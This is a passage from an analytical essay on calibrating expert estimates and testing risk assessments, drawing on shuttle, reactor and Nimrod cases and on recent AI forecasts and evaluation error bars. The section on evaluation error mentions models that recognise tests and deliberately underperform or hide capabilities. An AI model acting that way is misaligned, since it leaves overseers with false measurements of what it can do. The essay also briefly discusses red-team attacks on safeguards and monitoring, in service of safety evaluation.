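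Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower distributions. On new questions, its estimates were about twice as informative as equal-weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, because calibration scores of 0.5 and 0.6 are close together on a scale where experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. The trade is a good one for most purposes, but someone who mainly wants to avoid a dangerous value outside the interval has reason to prefer equal weights, or at least to calculate both.

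### The dispute over cross-validation

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would do better on questions that were not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is compatible with chance. Lin and Cheng extended the check to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but found no significant difference when they extended it again to 40.

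Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so a simple weighting by success gives them equal weight and a combined probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads seems to have done better and gets four times the other's weight, so the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this combination on the removed tail. Removing one of the heads likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about a hundred times worse than it really is.

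The example is extreme, but leaving out a question that an expert answered badly always makes that expert look better just before the test. Some of this bias probably remains when the analyst leaves out a fifth of the questions, in which case the 26 wins understate the advantage. Colson and Cooke also point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those of the standard software. That objection has some merit, although the code Colson and Cooke used, which came from an earlier study by Eggstaff and colleagues, also needed corrections after publication.

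Lin and Huang used the Brier score, which grades each probability separately by its squared distance from the outcome. Cooke also objects to this choice, because an expert who gives every toss of an unknown coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The Brier score is still a reasonable measure of single predictions, but it can miss the patterns across a set of predictions that a calibration test is meant to detect.

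Cooke's side has the stronger argument about bias, but both sides test seed questions against other seed questions because analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions. The results therefore show that experts who do well on some questions in a field tend to do well on similar ones. They also show that weighting can't make up for a panel without good experts. The typical advantage of weighting on new questions was a factor of 1.54 when the best expert passed the 5% test and 1.14 when the best expert failed.

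### What pooling and discussion do to intervals

Averaging percentiles failed so often because it discards the disagreement between experts. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 10 to 20 and another's from 50 to 60, averaging their percentiles gives 30 to 40, a range both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a distribution with two peaks and a 90% interval from about 11 to 59. Colson and Cooke complain that analysts still average percentiles because the calculation is easier, often without realising the effect.

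When experts disagree, averaging their probability distributions gives a wider distribution than the typical expert's own. If every expert were well calibrated, the average would usually be too wide. Since most are overconfident, the two errors partly cancel, which helps explain why equal weights failed on only one panel. But averaging doesn't help when the experts all make the same mistake, as physicists did with the speed of light around 1940, because the combined distribution is then as narrow and as wrong as any one of theirs.

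Discussion can remove disagreement, so it might make this problem worse. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* (Singh, Sinner et al., 2017) tested the effect of discussion on 14 experts on two bays in New Zealand. The experts estimated how much various threats would harm fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and biodiversity, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete loss). They gave a best estimate and an interval in individual interviews, and again after a workshop in which facilitators asked them to defend their views. They wrote down their final answers privately to limit the pressure to conform.

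The best estimates moved closer together for all four subjects, and the intervals widened by between 0.09 and 0.16 on average. The wider intervals fit neither groupthink nor polarisation. Singh and colleagues thought both would narrow the intervals, with groupthink bringing the estimates together and polarisation driving them apart. Part of the agreement came from clearer language. Before the workshop, some experts had named farming as a threat and others forestry or land clearing, when many of them were worried about the same thing, sediment washing into the sea.

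Nobody knows the true values, so the experiment can't show that workshops reduce overconfidence, although Singh and colleagues regard the wider intervals as evidence that they do. The experiment also had no control group, so the experts might have widened their intervals because they had more time to think. Each expert also chose a confidence level, of at least 50%, on both occasions. An expert who raised that level from 60% to 90% would give a wider interval without being any more doubtful.

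A wider interval is better only if the gain in coverage is worth the loss of precision. On the New Zealand scale, an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the truth but would be useless to a fisheries manager. Recchia and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which accounts for both coverage and precision. The score is best for a narrow distribution around the right answer, worse for a wide one that includes it, and worst for a narrow one far away. They averaged the probabilities within each group, and the experts' combined forecast scored better than the public's on all four questions.

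As *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) points out, experts who know about overconfidence may already have widened their intervals, so telling them to widen them further risks the overcorrection seen in the calibration researchers. Seed questions avoid this guesswork by showing how wide an expert's intervals are relative to that expert's actual errors.

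### Seed questions for AI risk

A seed question is useful only if skill in answering it predicts skill on the target question. An analyst might ask a fish biologist about next year's catch in a lake before asking how many carp will live there in ten years. Analysts have no equivalent question for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to ask about.

Engineers who assess flood defences face a milder version of this difficulty. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, applied Cooke's method to dikes along the Rhine because engineers often suspected that the legally required calculations overstated the chance of failure. The study compared the experts' estimates with model results. The comparison can reveal a disagreement, but only a long record of floods could show which is right. Flood experts can at least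 answer seed questions about past river levels and dikes that have failed.

For AI, the closest substitutes for known answers are probably results that will arrive within weeks. Before a developer tests a new model, an analyst could ask each expert for percentiles for the model's score on a set of hacking puzzles, or for the time a novice would save by using it. These questions closely resemble the claim, made in one part of a safety case, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They don't test whether the expert can judge what a score means for a real power grid.

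Red-team exercises, in which a developer has people attack its own system, raise questions closer to those a safety case must answer. Experts could predict how many hours the attackers will need to get past the safeguards, how many separate weaknesses they will find in two weeks, or what share of the attacks the monitoring will miss. The answers depend on a resourceful opponent, as they would in a real attack. But a red team has a deadline and a budget, and it stops before anyone gets hurt, while a hostile state could keep trying for a year. Developers also repair the weaknesses that red teams find, so each result applies to a system that has since changed.

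With either kind of question, ten answers about one model would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the calibration score treats the questions as independent and an expert who underestimates a model will probably underestimate it on all ten. It would be better to collect questions over several releases, preferably from more than one developer. More questions would also make the test stricter. The expert who missed four of ten answers got a calibration score of 0.10, but the same pattern over 30 independent questions would give a score of about 0.0003.

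Thirty questions can test an expert's 90% intervals, but not a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. Good performance on short-term questions also may not carry over to rare events. Weather forecasters' skill with tomorrow's temperature did not guarantee good calibration even on similar tasks. A bad score is more informative than a good one. If an expert's intervals keep missing next month's test results, there is strong reason to doubt their intervals for harder questions. Passing the test removes only that reason for doubt.

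## Safety estimates in nuclear power and spaceflight

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight gave very small probabilities of disaster long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. Reactors and spacecraft have since run long enough for some of those estimates to be checked against what happened. The comparison is rough because disasters are few, but it tests claims about rare catastrophes, which seed questions cannot do.

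### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA, the American space agency, how likely they had thought such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers said about 1 in 100 and management 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

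NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore refutes management's estimate. It does not confirm the engineers' estimate, because even if the risk had been the same on every flight, two losses in 135 would give a 95% interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

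Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk of earlier shuttle flights. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and the large reductions came only after the two accidents. The table compares this reconstruction with earlier estimates, most of them from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

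| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins company, from engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, using more failure data, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA management, 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, 1986 | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished NASA analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
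| NASA's full assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Reconstruction for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

A news report by collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks from NASA's reconstruction, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the shuttle had a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. Either the early crews were lucky or the reconstruction, whose modellers knew what had gone wrong, somewhat overstates the risk. But even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was probably several times too low for the early flights.

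Better evidence was available at the time. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket, and that special care might reduce it to slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubles the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets he had counted carried no crew, and that the chance of success with people on board was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

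NASA officials also treated past success as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket joints on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion meant that something was wrong. The 24 successful flights were also weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they exclude only loss rates above about 1 in 9.

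Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. An independent engineer put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made a rough allowance for faults nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission. No main-engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, but 135 flights are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 10,000.

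### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment uses data on how often smaller failures happen to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The first full assessment of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in which a team under Norman Rasmussen estimated how often the core of an American power reactor would melt.

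Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with one event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree begins with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and branches backward to its possible causes. Analysts multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

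Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of two pumps can provide emergency cooling, and each fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts in this way once in 10 million reactor-years. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing the cooling rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the core melts in this way once in about 900,000 reactor-years, or eleven times as often. The analyst repeats the calculation for other initial events and adds up the results.

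A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible accident sequences, so analysts have to select those they think are important. The total risk estimate leaves out the rest.

### The Lewis committee

Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a factor-of-five uncertainty, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. After much controversy, the commission asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. But they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", for reasons that included thin data, poor statistics and weak treatment of failures with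 a common cause.

One team needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, used to shut down a boiling-water reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000, so the chance for three is one in a trillion if rods fail independently. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one fails, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher, and there was no evidence for preferring either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

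The effect on the final result was smaller than this suggests. During a test in Germany, operators of an American-designed reactor found that its whole shutdown system was not working. From that one failure, Lewis and colleagues estimated that the chance of a shutdown system failing when needed was four to five times the study's figure.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's estimate, arguing that it was at most four times too low and most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed with the committee that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13.

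A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how a single cause can disable several systems. The builders had broken the rules for separating the cables of backup systems. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of replacement water was a pump intended for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

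The team later calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. The last four valves had failed because they used up their supply of compressed air, but the team treated their failure as a random event that might easily have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

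### Predicted and observed core melts

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about four times the predicted rate, but the table shows how much this ratio depends on how the accidents are counted.

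| What one counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 in 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Melted reactor cores (three at Fukushima) | 5 in 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 times |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Only accidents of a kind the study covered (Fukushima) | 1 in 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

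Counting cores treats the three at Fukushima as separate accidents, although one earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Stopping the count at about 4,000 reactor-years exaggerates the rate, because the period ends soon after an accident. The last row comes from an argument by Benjamin and colleagues that the study estimated known risks well. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, or for operators' actions like those at Chernobyl. But someone deciding whether to build a reactor needs to know the total risk, including the risks the analysts overlooked.

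The observed accident rate also depends on which reactors are counted. Rasmussen's team assessed American reactors cooled by ordinary water, and Chernobyl had a very different design. If the count includes only American commercial reactors, Three Mile Island is the only accident. With one accident, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. All these counts leave out experimental and military reactors, some of which had core melts in the 1950s and 1960s.

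The worldwide count gives some reason to think the study's estimate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years was too low, but it does not prove it. Three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000, are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's estimate. The observed rate also falls within the study's own range. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 5,000 with much confidence would take tens of thousands of reactor-years, and the reactors would change in the meantime.

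In *Overconfidence*, Plous quotes a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before Chernobyl. If he meant the risk for each reactor, 400 reactors would still have one meltdown every 25 years on average, so a single accident is weak evidence against his figure, even one that came so soon after he gave it.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, explains that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in the London Review of Books'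 *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, reports that the analysts left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The analysts did not properly assess the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. At the inquest, as Army Technology reported, the head of the ministry's team said the team had graded the explosion "improbable"; a higher grade would have required further action.

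The Nimrod Review also identified causes outside the safety case. It found that nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past failures of the hot-air ducts, and that resources shrank while demands on the fleet grew. Haddon-Cave later proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", a name that doesn't assume the system is safe.

One failure can't show how often safety cases go wrong. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident, so the inquiry did not reject the method. It had the benefit of hindsight, but fuel couplings beside a hot pipe are not an obscure danger.

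### What wider intervals would have caught

Wider intervals would have corrected some of these estimates. If Rasmussen's team had allowed for a factor of ten instead of five, their range would have extended to 1 in 2,000 and included every rate in the table of core melts. For the shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. They consider such a gap typical of complex systems with little operating experience. Rockets also failed more often in their early launches. In 15 of the launch systems they examined, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with a long-run failure rate of about 7% across all 19 systems.

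No reasonable widening of the uncertainty range would have corrected management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle. Multiplying it by five gives 1 in 20,000, still about 1,700 times lower than the reconstructed risk of the first flight. Because the estimate did not come from a careful analysis with a few omissions, it had to be replaced with one based on rocket failures.

Widening the uncertainty ranges of the inputs also does not correct a false assumption of independence. If each control rod were ten times as likely to fail, the chance of three independent failures would rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion. That is still a thousand times lower than the estimate that allows for a common cause. The analyst has to change the model to account for what the rods share.

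Omitted scenarios are harder still to correct for, because an event missing from the tree is in effect given a probability of zero, which multiplying by ten doesn't change. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, complains that reactor risk studies assume that ageing does no damage, that pressure vessels never fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they really do. An analyst can add an allowance for such omissions to the total, which may improve a decision about whether to run the plant but doesn't identify which part to inspect.

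Before the Challenger accident, engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence from past success and poorly tested models, and the accident inquiries also cited pressure to meet schedules and budgets. With the Nimrod aircraft, the open hazards often had no numerical estimate whose uncertainty range could be widened, so someone had to investigate them and act on the findings.

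### What the assessments got right

Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error contributed substantially to the risk of a core melt. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of the normal water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators who followed the team's priorities would have been focusing on these kinds of failure, although the team had not predicted that exact sequence.

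The study also led directly to a repair. A valve problem was the largest contributor to the estimated risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and by 1978 engineers had addressed it in the affected reactors. Identifying the largest contributor did not require an accurate estimate of the total risk, because an analyst who underestimates every hazard by the same factor still ranks them in the same order.

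Some errors also made the estimated risk too high. Rasmussen's team generally gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. They used cautious assumptions from safety regulation, and a smoothing step that inflated the overall risk estimate.

Methods have improved since then. Analysts now adjust the probability of human error for working conditions, and one method multiplies it by five when people are continually short of time. NASA's full shuttle assessments from 2003 onwards gave figures close to the actual loss rate of 1 in 68. This match is weaker evidence of better methods than it looks, because the analysts had already seen both accidents and the shuttle was safer by then.

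Rankings can also be wrong if analysts underestimate some hazards much more than others. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded.

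## Forecasts and risk assessments of AI

Predictions about AI can often be checked within months, because developers keep releasing models and publishing their test scores, whereas checking an estimate of reactor accidents takes decades of operation. Some forecasters gave intervals, so one can count how many results fell inside them. Most gave a single figure, which allows a check of their accuracy but not of their calibration. Someone who predicted a score of 60% when the result was 72% could be well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how wide an interval they would have given.

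### Forecasts with intervals

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four standard tests. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported the first results. Two of the four scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the score and the errors were independent, two or more misses in four would happen about 5% of the time. The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%. But progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers can correctly label pictures altered to fool them.

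Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored five of his own interval forecasts, most of them made as a member of an expert panel he joined in August 2025. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

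Three successes out of five is hard to interpret without the confidence level. If these were 90% intervals, two or more misses in five would happen by chance 8% of the time, and if they were 50% intervals, three successes is about what one would expect. The count is also provisional, because two of the three successes are forecasts for the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although low scores tend to grow exponentially. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while adding two points every six months would give 10%.

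An interval from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, did better. The Institute tests language models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events on which a lower score is better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, scored 0.101. In October 2025 the Institute extended this trend to predict that the best models would match superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the event inside that interval.

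Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* disputes the comparison between models and superforecasters. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and models now answer different ones, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It concerns how the Institute decided that the event had happened, and that decision can be as uncertain as the forecast.

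One expert's interval also leaves out the disagreement between experts. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel Todd joined, began with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If that variation is measured as variance, a forecast that pools the whole panel is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's.

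### Point forecasts

The table compares single-number forecasts with results. The first four rows give a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025. Three come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the SWE-bench row comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The other rows come from Todd. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

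| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
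| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Two were too low, one was too high and one was almost exactly right. The worst error matters for safety cases because it was on Cybench, which measures the kind of skill that a cyber safety case claims a model lacks. The OSWorld forecast also shows that the result used to score a forecast can be revised. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

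Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he estimated that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

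The best-documented forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate their own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. But it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The writers graded their own forecast, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised their first estimate from 65% to 75%.

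### Probabilities that forecasters gave to what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and it published the first accuracy results in September 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the scores AI reached on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%.

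How strongly this counts against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be at most about 1 in 11,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 270 on the experts'. If a single cause, such as faster growth in spending on AI, produced all four, the chance would be nearer 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The same companies and methods drive progress on most benchmarks, so the second case is closer to the truth. One in four events given a 25% chance should happen, so the Field Guide is wrong to describe experts who gave that probability to an event that happened as "off by a factor of four".

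Forecasts about mathematics were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected faster progress, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that implies a chance of about 6% for the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

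### The biological risk study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people make biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how this risk would change if models acquired various abilities.

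In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

Most participants did not expect models to do this until after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched such a group by April 2025. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

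The experts' probabilities of an epidemic are untested and will remain so for a long time. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher. The early result on the virology test doesn't justify moving all the way from 0.3% to 1.5%, because the higher figure assumed other abilities as well, and advising on an experiment is easier than carrying one out. But the result does show that a risk estimate can depend on a forecast of capability, and can go out of date as soon as that forecast fails.

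### What the error bar on a test score covers

The usual error bar on an AI evaluation covers chance variation in which questions were included in the test. Many benchmarks don't report even that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The sampling error itself is easy to understate, because test questions often come in related groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic showed that allowing for such groups can make the standard uncertainty more than three times as large. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, it grows by a factor of

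√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a model solves 12% of 200 hacking puzzles. Treating the results as independent gives a standard uncertainty of 2.3 percentage points. If the puzzles come in 20 groups of ten, with each group built around one kind of weakness, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the standard uncertainty grows by a factor of √5.5, or 2.3, to 5.4 points.

Tests of long tasks have few items because they are expensive to build. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons. Its test had 14 tasks that take a person at least eight hours until January 2026, when it increased the number to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For a model that succeeds on about half of these tasks, the increase reduces the standard uncertainty in its success rate from 13 percentage points to 9.

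Other errors, such as poor elicitation, stay the same size however many questions the test has. Contamination, where the test questions were in the training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately perform worse. A test may also measure something easier than the ability of concern, such as answering questions about laboratory work instead of doing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Such warnings indicate which way the estimate may be wrong, but they don't widen the interval.

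Outside evaluators often inherit a developer's measurement errors. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. With that many benchmarks, sampling error should be small, but if Anthropic had drawn out the model's abilities poorly, that one mistake would have made most of the scores too low.

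### An estimate of acceleration and its interval

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows how much a 95% interval can leave out. The study used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

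Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, which is below the interval. Either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models had understated their abilities, or other companies had tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

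New data changed the estimate less than new assumptions did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's models, was about 1.7. Adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. That revision is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't show that the error bars are generous. The two estimates use the same method and most of the same data, so their agreement doesn't test the method.

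Most of the METR team's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about a third wider than the statistical interval from the benchmark. METR stated no confidence level for the range, so nobody can score it properly, but it makes some allowance for errors in the analysis.

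The result surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's whole range is below METR's 95% interval, though some of METR's alternative analyses would put the speedup within his range.

### Company risk reports checked by outsiders

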